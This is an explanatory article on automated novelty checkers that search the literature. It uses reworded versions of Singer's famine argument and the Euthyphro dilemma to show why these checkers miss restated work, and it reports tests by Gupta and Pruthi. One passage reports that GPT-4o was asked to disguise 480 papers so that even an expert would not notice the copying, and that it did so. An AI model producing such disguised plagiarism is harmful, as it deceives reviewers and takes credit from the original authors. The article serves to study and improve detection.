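# Automated novelty checking by literature search, and why it misses reworded arguments

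## What a novelty check is asked to find

A novelty check searches earlier work to determine whether a text's claimed contribution already exists there. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) describe a research proposal, written by a language model, that passed an automated novelty check. The proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what an earlier paper had called a "weighted adjacency matrix" (a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected).

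Referees and supervisors have long checked novelty from memory and by reading. Language models connected to an academic search engine now do some of this work, most often as a filter inside systems that generate research ideas. The system discards a proposal if the check finds a substantially similar paper, and otherwise keeps it. The resonance graph belonged to a machine learning method, but an author can reword a philosophical argument in the same way, and an argument has no equations or code that would reveal the borrowing.

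### "Nothing found" and "new"

Calling an argument new means claiming that no earlier text contains it. A search can check only some earlier texts, because others are in books that nobody has scanned or in languages that the search engine does not cover. One earlier text containing the argument is enough to refute the claim, but if the search finds nothing, either no such text exists or the search missed it. How much weight a result of "nothing found" deserves therefore depends on the check's recall, which is the share of true sources that it finds.

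The result of a novelty check depends on what the check looks for. Strasser (2023), in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, describes an experiment in which she and two colleagues further trained GPT-3, an early large language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They ran the model's answers to philosophical questions through Turnitin, a commercial service that compares a submitted text with a large collection of existing texts, to which they added the training texts. Turnitin reported an overall similarity of 5% (anything below 10 to 15% is considered ordinary for honest work) and flagged no passage as similar to the training texts. A separate search for matching strings found only stock phrases of analytic philosophy.

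Experts on Dennett saw his real answer alongside four from the model and picked the right one only about half the time. Strasser calls the model's sentences novel but their content philosophically similar, and thinks it at least arguable that the model borrowed ideas without credit. The experiment shows that a lack of matching text is weak evidence that an argument is new. It does not establish that the model reworded any particular argument of Dennett's, because nobody compared the answers with his works premise by premise.

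### The parts of a check

In logic, an argument is a set of statements in which some (the premises) are offered as reasons to accept another (the conclusion). A restatement is a text that gives the argument or method of an earlier text, its source, in different words, with the parts matching one to one. This narrow definition corresponds to the top score on the five-point scale that Gupta and Pruthi gave their expert readers, which is for a one-to-one mapping onto one or two closely related papers. A mixture of pieces from two or three papers scores a four, and influence, shared topic and partial overlap score lower.

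Finding a restatement takes two steps. The retrieval step searches the literature for candidates, which are earlier texts worth comparing with the one under examination. The comparison step determines whether each candidate already contains the contribution. A failure in either step is enough to miss a restatement, because the search may not return the source, or the comparison may misclassify the source as merely related work.

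The retrieval step is more constrained because it must quickly narrow millions of texts to a few dozen, which leaves no time to analyze each one's argument. It relies on quicker ways to judge whether two texts are related, and nearly all systems use one or both of the following.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model assigns to a text. The model is trained to give related texts similar embeddings. A passage on famine relief will normally be closer to one on refugee aid than to one on bridge design, even if the first two share few words. OpenScholar, an academic search system that Gupta and Pruthi tested, uses 237 million embeddings of passages from 45 million papers.

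Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how close two embeddings are. Each embedding is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow from a common starting point. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A search engine computes an embedding for the query and returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to it. The score measures how related two texts are, but it doesn't show whether they are related in subject, style or reasoning.

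Lexical retrieval ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so "adjacency" counts for far more than "method". The standard formula, BM25, is fast and hard to beat when the searcher and the author use the same terms. But the word "resonance" in a query adds nothing to the score of a paper that uses "weighted adjacency matrix" throughout instead.

Examples with known answers make it easiest to judge whether these signs lead to the right text. Moral philosophy has good examples because its best-known arguments are short and their main premises are explicit.

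### Singer's argument in administrative words

In November 1971, about nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care. The philosopher Peter Singer responded with a 1972 essay, which Giving What We Can reprints in full as *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. He assumes that suffering and death from such causes are bad, and adds the principle that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. The principle applies no matter how far away the people in need are, or how many others could help but do not.

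The remaining premises are factual, and Singer spreads them over several pages. Relief organisations can direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as well as to someone on the giver's own street. People in rich countries spend a good deal on things they do not need, such as new clothes bought to look well dressed. He concludes that it is wrong for them not to give this money away, so giving it is a duty rather than an act of charity.

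The right-hand column below is an invention, composed for comparison with Singer's essay. It puts the same argument into the vocabulary of public administration.

| Role | Singer's essay, in summary | Administrative rewording (composed) |
|---|---|---|
| Premise about what is bad | Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. | Mortality and distress arising from unmet subsistence and clinical requirements constitute adverse outcomes. |
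| Principle | If we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. | Any party able to avert an adverse outcome, at no cost of equivalent ethical weight, is obliged to avert it, whether or not a statute so provides. |
| Factual premise | People in rich countries can prevent such suffering with money they now spend on things they do not need, and would lose nothing comparable. | Households in high-income jurisdictions can avert such outcomes by transferring discretionary balances to humanitarian agencies, at no cost of equivalent ethical weight. |
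| Conclusion | They ought to give that money away, and it is wrong not to. | Such households are obliged to transfer those balances, and retention constitutes non-compliance. |

A good checker should return a match here and name Singer's essay as the source. Each part on the right plays the same role in the argument as its counterpart on the left, although the two columns share hardly any content words. The match depends on reading "obliged" and "non-compliance" as moral terms, since reading them as legal terms would produce a different argument. This is why the composed principle mentions statutes.

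The rewording also leaves out Singer's example of a man who walks past a shallow pond, sees a child drowning and ought to wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy. This is among the most famous parts of the essay, and anyone searching from memory would search for it. But the example only illustrates Singer's principle, so an author can leave it out without changing any premise, and can also use it to argue for a different conclusion.

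### Singer's two principles

Singer states his principle in a strong and a moderate version. The table gives the strong version. The moderate version requires us to prevent only what is *very* bad, and only when we can do so without sacrificing "anything morally significant". The two sentences are otherwise almost identical and appear a paragraph apart in the same essay.

Suppose a woman has savings that could either pay for her daughter's university course or keep several refugees alive. Under the strong principle, she ought to give the money away, because the course matters much less than several lives. The moderate principle doesn't require her to, because the course is morally significant, and that is enough to exempt those savings.

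According to Singer, the strong principle seems to require giving to the level of marginal utility, the point at which giving more would cause the giver and her dependants as much suffering as it relieved. She would then be almost as poor as a Bengali refugee. The moderate principle may require much less, since one could hold that reducing a family to that level is itself significantly bad. Singer still expects that it would require people to give so much that the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear.

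Singer thought the strong principle correct and offered the moderate one to show how much follows even from a premise he considered undeniable. The philosopher John Arthur claimed that the moderate principle implies little or no duty to help. In a later postscript, Singer rejected that claim because most people admit to spending considerable sums on things that are insignificant by their own standards. But he agreed that the moderate principle makes the duty too easy to avoid.

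The strong principle implies the moderate one, since a person who gives up nothing morally significant gives up nothing of comparable importance either. But someone can accept the moderate principle and reject the strong one without contradiction.

Summaries of the essay differ in which version of Singer's principle they report. Giving What We Can presents the strong principle as his core argument, while an online *Study Guide* to the essay lists four premises, the last of which is the moderate principle under the name "rescue principle". Both summaries are faithful to something Singer wrote, but a checker asked whether they state the same argument should return no match, because they differ on how much a person must give. Treating them as a single argument with an adjustable premise would make the check miss the point on which Singer and Arthur disagreed.

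A checker that judged novelty by similarity of wording would get both this pair and the administrative rewording wrong, treating the two principles as the same and the rewording as new.

### The dilemma about the gods and the ideal observer

In Plato's *Euthyphro* (Benjamin Jowett's translation, Project Gutenberg), Euthyphro defines the holy as what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro says the first. Socrates replies that the definition then fails, because it gives an attribute of holiness and not its essence. The gods love the holy because it is already holy, but a thing is dear to them because they love it. Being holy and being dear to the gods therefore cannot be the same.

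Modern philosophers usually raise the question about divine command theory, the view that acts are obligatory because God commands them. Bass's *Divine Command Theory without a Divine Commander* describes a problem with each answer. If an act is right solely because God commands it, rightness is arbitrary, and a command to be cruel would have made cruelty a duty. If God commands the act because it is right, it would be right without God's command.

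The same question arises for ideal observer theory, which explains right and wrong by the reactions of an imagined perfect judge. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, this judge knows every non-ethical fact, vividly perceives what everyone affected would experience, and has no interests or passions that could distort the verdict. Is an act right because such an observer would approve of it, or would the observer approve because it is right? If the approval makes the act right, rightness seems to depend on whatever the observer happens to favour. If the observer only detects that the act is right, we still need to explain what makes it right.

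The dilemma about the observer is a structural analogue of the one about the gods, meaning that it has the same pattern of relations but a different subject. Walden (2015), in *The Euthyphro Dilemma*, generalizes the pattern by replacing value with any property, valuing with any attitude or activity, and the gods with any class of individuals. He then asks whether things have the property because of those attitudes or activities, or independently of them. Both dilemmas are instances of this question. Heathwood, in *Could Morality Have a Source?*, likewise groups the theories that the two dilemmas challenge under constructivism, the view that things have their moral properties because of the attitudes or practices of actual or hypothetical observers.

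Robert Adams, who defends a divine command theory based on the commands of a loving God, disputes the parallel between the two theories. He objects that a merely hypothetical being leaves some questions unanswered. He thinks a loving God could have laid down different rules on euthanasia, so there is no fact about which rules such a being *would* lay down, whereas an actual God can simply choose. Bass replies that if any acceptable choice will do, no deity is needed to make it, and an ideal observer could endorse a majority vote. If Adams is right, a philosopher cannot transfer the dilemma just by replacing God with an ideal observer, because the charge of arbitrariness depends on the commands possibly being different, and that possibility needs separate support when the commander is imaginary.

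A checker should therefore classify this pair as disputed, report the shared pattern, name the substitution that turns one dilemma into the other, and leave the verdict to a reader. That verdict will depend largely on what the later author claims. Plato anticipated the question about the observer as a kind of dilemma, but presenting it as an objection to ideal observer theory may be a contribution if nobody has raised it against that theory before.

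## How a literature-searching novelty checker works

A literature-searching novelty checker extracts the claims a text makes, turns them into queries and runs the searches. It then filters the results, compares the remaining papers with the claims and reports a verdict. Each step works only with what the previous step passed on.

### The 2024 loop

Much of the current design goes back to two systems from 2024. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that generates machine learning ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. Before running an experiment, the program uses a language model to search for similar work on Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine, and discards ideas that are too close to existing papers. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a system with a similar filter and compares its ideas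 with those of human researchers.

The two differ in detail, but in outline the model reads a proposal, writes a query, looks at the results and writes the next query. It stops after 10 rounds or 100 papers, keeps the 10 papers it considers most relevant, and compares the proposal with each in turn. One match is enough to discard the proposal. In the version that Si and colleagues used, the filter removed about 1% of proposals, but that figure alone does not show whether the rest were new.

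The queries consist of keywords from the proposal itself. A relevant paper that lacks those keywords may never appear, as Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*. They also describe the system of Lu and colleagues, in which the program looks for a fixed phrase in the model's output declaring the idea novel or not novel. If the model has not produced one by the last round, the program counts the idea as novel, just as it would after a thorough search that found nothing.

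According to *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), most systems that generate research ideas still check novelty by searching the literature and then asking a model to judge. Newer checkers have changed what happens at each step. One of the best documented is OpenNovelty, which Zhang, Tan and colleagues published with its prompts in January 2026 (*OpenNovelty*). They have run it on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference.

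### Extracting the claims

OpenNovelty first reduces the full text of a paper to a few short statements. A language model writes a phrase of 5 to 15 words for the core task, the main problem the paper addresses, and lists up to three contributions. For each contribution, it copies the authors' claim, in at most 40 words, and adds a description of at most 60 words. It takes contributions only from the title, abstract, introduction and conclusion, where it looks for cues such as "We propose".

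When a checker works claim by claim, an old argument inside an otherwise new paper gets its own search. Even experts struggle to judge whole proposals and often disagree about what counts as novel, which is one reason *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* treats the single claim as the basic unit.

The checker can already miss a restatement at the extraction step, because the extractor may leave out the part that the new text shares with its source. Zhang and colleagues define a contribution as something like a new method, algorithm, dataset or theoretical formalism, and a philosophical argument fits that list poorly. If someone published the administrative rewording of Singer's argument as a paper, the extractor would probably pick out the conclusion, that households in high-income jurisdictions are obliged to transfer discretionary balances to humanitarian agencies. The argument depends mainly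 on the principle about averting adverse outcomes, but the extractor may omit that principle if the author presents it as a background assumption. The later searches would then look for the policy conclusion and not for the argument behind it.

Tighter limits make this more likely. The NoveltyScope prototype (Tian and Liang, 2026) extracts at most two contributions and limits each description to 20 words, but the reworded principle alone has 27.

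### Writing the queries

OpenNovelty generates three queries from the core task statement and three from each contribution statement, for a total of 6 to 12 per paper. In each group of three, one query keeps the paper's terminology and the other two paraphrase it. This is a form of query expansion, which means searching with several phrasings of the same question so that the results depend less on one choice of words. Zhang and colleagues adopted it because subfields often have different names for the same concept. In their example, a paper on training language-model agents, the paraphrases replace "multi-turn" with "multi-step" and "reinforcement learning" with "RL".

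The variants stay this close to the original because the prompt requires the model to preserve the exact meaning and use only established terms of the field, with the instruction "do not invent new synonyms". These rules keep the queries on topic, but they also limit how far the search can move from the new text's vocabulary towards that of its source.

Another rule could help with some rewordings. The model should leave out names the paper coins and describe the method in general technical terms, but keep the claim's distinctive words. Both instructions apply to the "resonance graph" that Gupta and Pruthi describe. If the model treats the phrase as a coinage, it may search for a matrix of connection strengths and find the earlier paper, but if it treats "resonance" as an established term, it will keep the word in every query.

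The table shows three invented queries that a model could write for the reworded Singer argument. They follow OpenNovelty's format and 15-word limit.

| Vocabulary | Query (composed) |
|---|---|
| The new text's own terms | Find papers about obligations of high-income households to transfer discretionary balances to humanitarian agencies |
| Other terms from public administration | Find papers about fiscal transfer requirements on high-income households for humanitarian funding |
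| Terms from moral philosophy | Find papers about whether affluent people have a moral duty to give to famine relief |

Singer writes of famine, affluence, duty and charity, and none of these words appears in the first two queries. The query in philosophical terms would probably find his essay, but the rules discourage it. "Famine relief" is narrower than "humanitarian agencies", and the model is not allowed to narrow the scope. The text also looks like public administration, so a model that uses the field's established terms will tend to search only within that field.

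A capable model might well recognise Singer's argument from its training, because the essay is famous. But OpenNovelty prompts the model only for paraphrases and has no step in which it can name an earlier text it recalls. Zhang and colleagues avoid relying on the model's memory because models sometimes invent references. A checker could use such a recollection as a lead and search for the named work to confirm it. This would help less with obscure sources, which the model is less likely to recall.

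### Searching

OpenNovelty sends its queries unchanged to WisPaper, an academic search engine that accepts ordinary sentences, and typically gets back hundreds or thousands of papers. The search is deliberately broad because later steps can remove an irrelevant paper but cannot recover a missing one. It still cannot find papers that WisPaper does not index, which Zhang and colleagues say may include very recent preprints and papers in languages other than English.

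This step has a reasonable chance of matching the reworded argument to Singer's essay, because the rewording keeps the original subject. Humanitarian agencies and famine relief are related topics, so a search by embeddings may return the essay even for the administrative queries. However, there is a large literature on aid, and most of it uses words closer to the query, so it may rank above the essay.

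Short queries are part of the difficulty, since a whole argument doesn't fit in 15 words. Shahid and colleagues' Idea Novelty Checker also searches with keywords and possible titles, but it adds a search that uses the entire idea as the query and compares it with passages of about 500 words from other papers. Such a query could contain all of Singer's premises and be compared with the passage where he states his principle, but its vocabulary would still be administrative.

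Tian and Liang combine lexical retrieval with embeddings. For each query, BM25 produces one ranking and the embeddings another. A paper receives a score of 1/(60 + rank) from each. The system adds the two scores, then sums the totals over all queries for the same claim. This favours papers that do well in both rankings. If the source of a restatement comes 1st by embeddings and 500th by BM25, it scores 1/61 + 1/560, or about 0.018. A merely related paper that comes 20th in both rankings scores 2/80, or 0.025, and finishes ahead of the source.

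NoveltyScope searches a fixed collection, which held 1,167 papers in the version Tian and Liang inspected. It indexes only titles and abstracts, so it can miss an argument that appears only in the body of a paper. For an older essay without an abstract, it would have little more than the title to match.

A checker can also search by following citations, which does not depend on wording. The system in *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026) collects the papers that the new text cites, then the papers those cite, and prioritizes works that several of them cite. This can find earlier work that uses older terminology, provided that the author cites something that leads to it. If the administrative paper cited only work on public finance, Singer's essay might be too many citations away to be found.

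MemoNoveltyAgent also keeps a store of about 32,000 novelty claims from more than 8,000 papers accepted at ICLR between 2017 and 2025. It groups them by embedding into roughly 400 clusters, and a language model then splits the larger clusters into themes of at most 15 claims. To check a new claim, the system finds the stored claims with the closest embeddings, selects one or two of their themes, and reads every claim in them. It can therefore find a differently worded source if another claim in the same theme shares the new claim's vocabulary. According to *MemoNoveltyAgent*, this recovers papers that ordinary search misses because of terminology. But the grouping itself starts from embeddings, so a matching claim won't lead the system to a source whose vocabulary places it in a different cluster.

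### Filtering the results

The filter reduces the search results to a few dozen candidates. Zhang and colleagues give the numbers for their worked example, a paper with three contributions.

| Stage | Core-task queries | Contribution queries |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 774 | 1,554 |
| Papers with the top match rating | 210 | 336 |
| After removal of duplicates | 163 | no separate figure |
| Highest-ranked papers kept | 50 | 30 (10 per contribution) |

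Seven of the remaining 80 papers appear in both columns, which leaves 73 of the original 2,328 results.

The match rating removes the most papers, 1,782 in this example. WisPaper assesses each result against one or more criteria, and OpenNovelty keeps only the papers that fully satisfy all of them. The source of a reworded argument is at particular risk of being removed because it may contain the same idea without the query's terms. If WisPaper looked for households, discretionary balances and humanitarian agencies, it might rate Singer's essay a partial match, and OpenNovelty would then discard the essay even though the search had found it.

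OpenNovelty examines some of the 73 papers more closely than others. It sorts the 50 core-task papers into a map of the field and briefly compares the new paper with its nearest neighbours on that map. It compares only the candidates from the contribution queries, 30 at most, with the new paper's claims in detail. A source that ranks 11th for its contribution may therefore never be compared in detail.

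The Idea Novelty Checker first keeps the 100 papers with the highest cosine similarity to the idea. A language model then ranks these by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application domain, and the top ten go on to the comparison. Shahid and colleagues added the second ranking because embeddings capture these separate aspects poorly. Papers that match on every aspect come first, followed by those that share the application domain and purpose. If an idea applies an old method to a new domain, an earlier paper on that method can therefore rank below papers that address the same problem in the same field as the idea.

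### Comparing candidates with the claims

At this step, a language model reads the texts themselves. OpenNovelty gives it the new paper, the list of claims and one candidate at a time. Rewording should matter least here, because a model that has both texts can work out that "adverse outcomes" include suffering and death. The full text also matters because an abstract may give a conclusion without its premises.

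For each claim, the model returns one of three verdicts. "Can refute" means the candidate already contains substantially similar ideas, methods or findings. "Cannot refute" means the candidate does not provide enough evidence against the claim. "Unclear" covers cases with too little detail or an ambiguous overlap.

A verdict of "can refute" requires word-for-word quotations from both papers. A program then looks for each quotation in the text it supposedly comes from, allowing for small errors. If it cannot verify the evidence, it changes the verdict to "cannot refute".

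This rule protects authors from accusations based on invented passages, but it also discards some correct verdicts. In a made-up example, the model returns "can refute" for 20 claims and is right about 15 of them. The quotations fail for four of the wrong verdicts and three of the right ones. The downgrade leaves 13 refutations, 12 of them correct. False accusations fall from five to one, but three real overlaps now pass as unrefuted.

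Zhang and colleagues accept this trade-off because they consider a false accusation more harmful to an author than a missed overlap. That priority is sensible in peer review, where a false accusation could get a paper rejected. Someone who wants to know whether an argument is new may prefer to risk false matches, because they are trying to avoid missing a source.

The quotation check tests whether the quoted passages exist, not whether they resemble each other, so it doesn't directly penalise rewording. A sentence from Singer and its administrative counterpart could both pass. But Singer spreads his factual premises over several pages, and each quotation can be at most 90 words, so the model would have to copy several pairs of passages accurately to show that the whole argument matches.

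Tian and Liang handle failed quotations differently. NoveltyScope keeps the suspected overlap as a qualified remark, which the later scoring step treats as a weaker sign of low novelty. A restatement can therefore still affect the result if the model recognises it but misquotes it.

OpenNovelty runs a separate check for copied text. It has a label for paraphrased passages, but the prompt requires at least 30 consecutive words of verbatim overlap before the model may report anything. A text reworded throughout cannot meet that condition.

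The comparison also depends on what counts as a difference. Shahid and colleagues call an idea novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a unique way, or applies them to a new domain. The reworded Singer argument could pass this test even with his essay among the candidates, because the model might treat public administration as a new domain. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides a claim into problem framing, core mechanism, key insight and application domain, and compares each part with earlier work, so a reader can see whether only the domain has changed.

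Authors' accounts of how their work relates to earlier papers can also mislead a checker, since someone who restates an argument will usually present it as new. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system modelled on how expert reviewers assess novelty, which includes checking claims independently. The system extracts the content of a submission, retrieves and summarises related work, and then makes a structured comparison. A prompt in the 2025 preprint instructs the model not to accept the authors' positioning of their work without verification.

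### Reporting the verdict

The last step of OpenNovelty arranges the stored verdicts, quotations and paper lists into a report without further use of a language model. In the report, "cannot refute" may mean that the candidate differs from the claim, that it overlaps in part, or that its quotations failed the check. The system's statistics also count "unclear" together with "cannot refute".

Zhang and colleagues warn that "cannot refute" means only that no retrieved paper refutes the claim. The reworded Singer argument would get the same overall result whether the search missed his essay, the filter dropped it or the model misquoted it. The report lists the papers that the system retrieved, but only a reader who already knows the essay can notice that it is missing.

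NoveltyScope turns its findings into a score from 1 to 5. One model role argues that the paper has little novelty, and another argues that it has much. A third assigns the score, and a fourth can request one revision. Tian and Liang instruct these roles not to treat a lack of refutations, or a search that found little, as evidence of novelty. None of the roles can search again, so they cannot fill gaps in the evidence.

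### What the systems' own tests measured

Zhang and colleagues leave the evaluation of OpenNovelty to future work. They plan to build a benchmark from papers whose reviewers cited specific earlier work against a novelty claim, and to use it to measure the retrieval step's recall and compare search engines. They also plan to compare the system's refutations with expert judgments and its assessments with reviewers' novelty scores. So far they report only that a preliminary analysis suggests the system can find related papers that authors may overlook.

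The other four systems come with test results, but each test measured something different.

| System | Test material | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea Novelty Checker (Shahid and colleagues) | 32 research ideas, each with the same 10 papers for every method | Agreement with expert labels | About 13% higher than existing approaches |
| Afzal and colleagues | 182 submissions to ICLR 2025 | Agreement with human reviewers' novelty assessments | 86.5% alignment with their reasoning, 75.3% agreement with their conclusions |
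| *MemoNoveltyAgent* | 50 submissions to ICLR 2025 | 118 yes-or-no questions about the quality of the report | 9.30 out of 10, against 8.18 for GPT-5 DeepResearch |
| NoveltyScope (Tian and Liang) | 50 papers, 10 at each of five novelty levels | Average distance from the reference score | 1.16 to 1.48 points, against 1.68 for embedding similarity alone |

None of these tests measures how often a checker finds the known source of a reworded argument (its recall on such arguments).

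Shahid and colleagues fixed the ten papers to compare the prompts fairly, so this test covers only the comparison step. The experts, two of the authors, based their labels on those ten papers. In an earlier round without this restriction, they drew on their wider knowledge and disagreed more often. The restriction makes the labels more consistent, but if an idea's source is not among the ten, the idea would count as novel, and a checker that called it novel would be marked correct.

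Afzal and colleagues show that a model can often reach the same conclusion as a reviewer, for similar reasons. But a reviewer who does not know the source may call a restated argument new, and a checker that makes the same mistake then gets credit for agreeing.

The checklist in *MemoNoveltyAgent* covers fluency, faithfulness to the cited papers, completeness, depth and adherence to the required format. Without the store of earlier claims, the completeness score fell from 9.20 to 8.76, which suggests that the store adds relevant material. The drop does not show that ordinary search had missed the added papers because of their wording. A second test compared the reports with the novelty comments in the original reviews. MemoNoveltyAgent covered these comments better than the other systems, scoring 4.47 out of 5, but the comments were limited by how well the reviewers knew the literature.

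Tian and Liang took their reference scores from RINoBench, a benchmark that Schopf and Färber built for judging research ideas (*Is this Idea Novel?*, 2026). Because the sample has ten papers at each level, a program that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 points on average. Only one of the four NoveltyScope configurations does better, with an average error of 1.16. Tian and Liang report no confidence intervals, and with 50 papers a difference this small could be due to chance.

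## What tests of novelty checkers have found

To measure how often a checker finds the source of a reworded text, a tester needs texts whose sources are known. Gupta and Pruthi obtained such texts by asking experts to trace AI-written research documents back to earlier papers, and by having a language model reword 480 papers.

### Fifty documents read with suspicion

The experts examined 50 documents. Ten were papers that Lu and colleagues had showcased as output of *The AI Scientist*, and four were proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. Gupta and Pruthi generated the other 36 by running Si and colleagues' code with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Those 36 covered 12 topics from the experts' own research fields within natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

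Gupta and Pruthi told the 13 experts to assume that a proposal was probably existing research in other words, and to look for the original paper. Reviewers normally have no particular reason to suspect copying when they rate a proposal's novelty. When an expert gave a score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the suspected source's authors and adjusted the score based on their reply.

| Score | All documents | Documents with a score verified by source authors |
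|---|---|---|
| 5 (one-to-one match with one or two papers) | 9 (18%) | 7 (14%) |
| 4 (mixture of two or three papers) | 9 (18%) | 5 (10%) |
| 3 (partial overlap) | 16 (32%) | 4 (8%) |
| 2 (slight similarity) | 14 (28%) | 2 (4%) |
| 1 (original) | 2 (4%) | 0 |

Source authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) were copied or heavily borrowed. Including six more documents whose source authors did not respond raises the figure to 36%. Only a score of 5 counts as a restatement in the narrow sense, and 14% of the documents have a verified 5.

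The experts' suspicion produced some false accusations. Gupta and Pruthi contacted source authors only about documents that first scored 4 or 5, so the six documents with verified scores of 2 or 3 must have started higher. Source authors therefore upheld 12 of the 18 accusations they answered. At the same rate, they would have upheld four of the six unanswered ones, bringing the total to 16 documents, or 32%.

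The study did not correct for sources that the experts missed. Nobody re-examined the documents with low scores, and the experts had limited time, so Gupta and Pruthi think their figures probably understate the copying. On the other hand, experts chose three of the five proposals they received and may have picked those that reminded them of a known paper, which would raise the figures. The sample of only 50 documents also leaves a wide margin of error, roughly 14% to 37% around the verified figure of 24%. The study did not put human-written proposals through the same procedure, so it does not show whether people restate earlier work less often.

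All the documents with a score of 5 had already passed an automated novelty check. Gupta and Pruthi also gave the 12 verified cases to OpenScholar and Turnitin. OpenScholar suggested four or five related papers for each document, but included the source for only one. Turnitin never identified the source.

### Two restatements in detail

The proposal with the "resonance graph", titled "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", is one of the four examples from Si and colleagues. Its source is *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and two co-authors on uncertainty quantification for black-box language models, which means estimating how far to trust the output of a model whose inner workings are hidden. According to Gupta and Pruthi, each component of the proposal corresponds to a specific section of that paper. The proposal renames the parts and presents them in a different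 order. Lin and the co-authors agreed that the two methods match.

However, the proposal kept the source's term for its subject, "uncertainty quantification", which appears in both titles, so a keyword search could have found the source. The published account does not show whether the filter failed to retrieve the paper or retrieved it and classified it as different. Expert reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had also read this proposal without identifying the source, probably because they were asked to rate novelty and feasibility, not to look for a match.

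The other case is "DualDiff", a paper generated by The AI Scientist about diffusion models, which learn to produce data by removing noise step by step. DualDiff combines the outputs of two such models, one for lower-resolution and one for higher-resolution data, using learned weights. Gupta and Pruthi trace it to *Switch Diffusion Transformer*, a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues. Both papers use the same gating mechanism to set the weights. DualDiff's "diversity loss" closely resembles the earlier paper's "diffusion prior loss", since both are training penalties calculated from distances between pairs. Gu and colleagues had already described training at several resolutions in a 2023 paper. The AI Scientist ran 20 rounds of searches for papers to cite but did not cite Park and colleagues.

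DualDiff is a less clear-cut restatement than the resonance graph. One part is identical to the source, another is only analogous, and the use of two resolutions comes from elsewhere. Park and colleagues confirmed the match, but a more detailed description of the methods could reveal differences that a broader one leaves out.

### The test with 480 reworded papers

The expert study found too few restatements to test checkers properly, so Gupta and Pruthi made more. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the titles and abstracts of 40 papers on each of the 12 topics. For each paper, they asked for a proposal with the same method and central insight but new terminology and a new motivation, disguised so well that even an expert comparing the two texts would not notice the copying. They used GPT-4o because Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to plagiarise.

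They then tested both models as checkers in three settings. In the first, the model received the proposal and its source and only had to recognise the match. In the second, it had to identify the source from memory. In the third, it had to search Semantic Scholar using the same loop as Lu and colleagues and Si and colleagues, but limited to 5 rounds and 50 papers.

| Checker | Given the source | From memory | With search |
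|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 1.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 32.7% | 68.5% |

Models rarely failed to match a reworded argument to its source when they were given both texts, even though the rewording was meant to fool an expert. They failed much more often when they had to find the source themselves.

GPT-4o probably did so much better from memory because it wrote the disguised proposals, as Gupta and Pruthi point out. This may also have helped it search, since it could be good at guessing which ordinary term it had replaced with an unusual one. Claude's 51.3% is therefore probably the better guide to how these models would do on texts that someone else had reworded.

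Gupta and Pruthi submitted only 36 of the proposals to OpenScholar and Turnitin, because each submission took manual work. Neither service caught any, which is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%. Turnitin's failure is unsurprising, because it looks for matching text and the prompt had told GPT-4o to avoid such matches. OpenScholar's failure is more informative, because it searches by embeddings as well as keywords and so does not need the same wording to find a match.

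Every proposal in this test was a restatement, so the percentages measure recall. A program that called everything copied would score 100%. The test doesn't measure how often a checker would wrongly flag an original proposal as copied.

### How much of the loss comes from the search

These results make it possible to estimate how often the search found the source. A checker with search needs both the retrieval step and the comparison step to succeed, so its recall is the product of two shares:

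recall with search = share of sources that reach the comparison × share of those that the model recognises

Dividing a model's recognition rate when it has to search for the source by its rate when it is given the source estimates how often the search finds the source. This assumes the model is equally likely to recognise a source in both cases. The estimate is about 58% for Claude (51.3% / 88.8%) and about 77% for GPT-4o (68.5% / 89.0%). The next table applies these estimates to 100 restatements.

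| Outcome per 100 restatements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Source never reaches the comparison | 42.2 | 23.0 |
| Source reaches it, but the model does not recognise it | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Caught | 51.3 | 68.5 |

By these estimates, the search accounts for 87% of Claude's misses and 73% of GPT-4o's. Gupta and Pruthi also conclude that finding the source is the bottleneck. "Search" here includes the filter that cuts the results to the most relevant papers, so the filter may have removed some sources that appeared in the results.

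The estimate depends on recognition being equally good in both settings, which Gupta and Pruthi did not test. After a search, the model compares the proposal with several papers, most of which are not the source. If this makes it less accurate, the comparison step causes more of the misses than the table shows. Claude's recognition rate would have to fall from 89% to below about 68% before the comparison lost more sources than the search. For GPT-4o, a fall to about 81% would be enough, so the conclusion is less certain for that model.

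Gupta and Pruthi think their test is easier than real use because each proposal has a single source, while a system trying to be original may combine several. The source papers also made the test easier. They came from the literature search in Si and colleagues' system, which uses Semantic Scholar, so the search engine in the test was known to contain all of them.

Two other features made the test harder. The prompt told GPT-4o to replace keywords, which an author who unknowingly restates an argument has no reason to do. The search was also half as long as in Si and colleagues' original filter. Because these differences have opposing effects, 51% and 69% are at best rough guides to the recall of a checker in use. Both figures also come from 2024 models and papers in a single technical field. Results may differ for philosophical arguments, because philosophers more often apply an old pattern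 of reasoning to a new subject.

### Benchmarks for the comparison step

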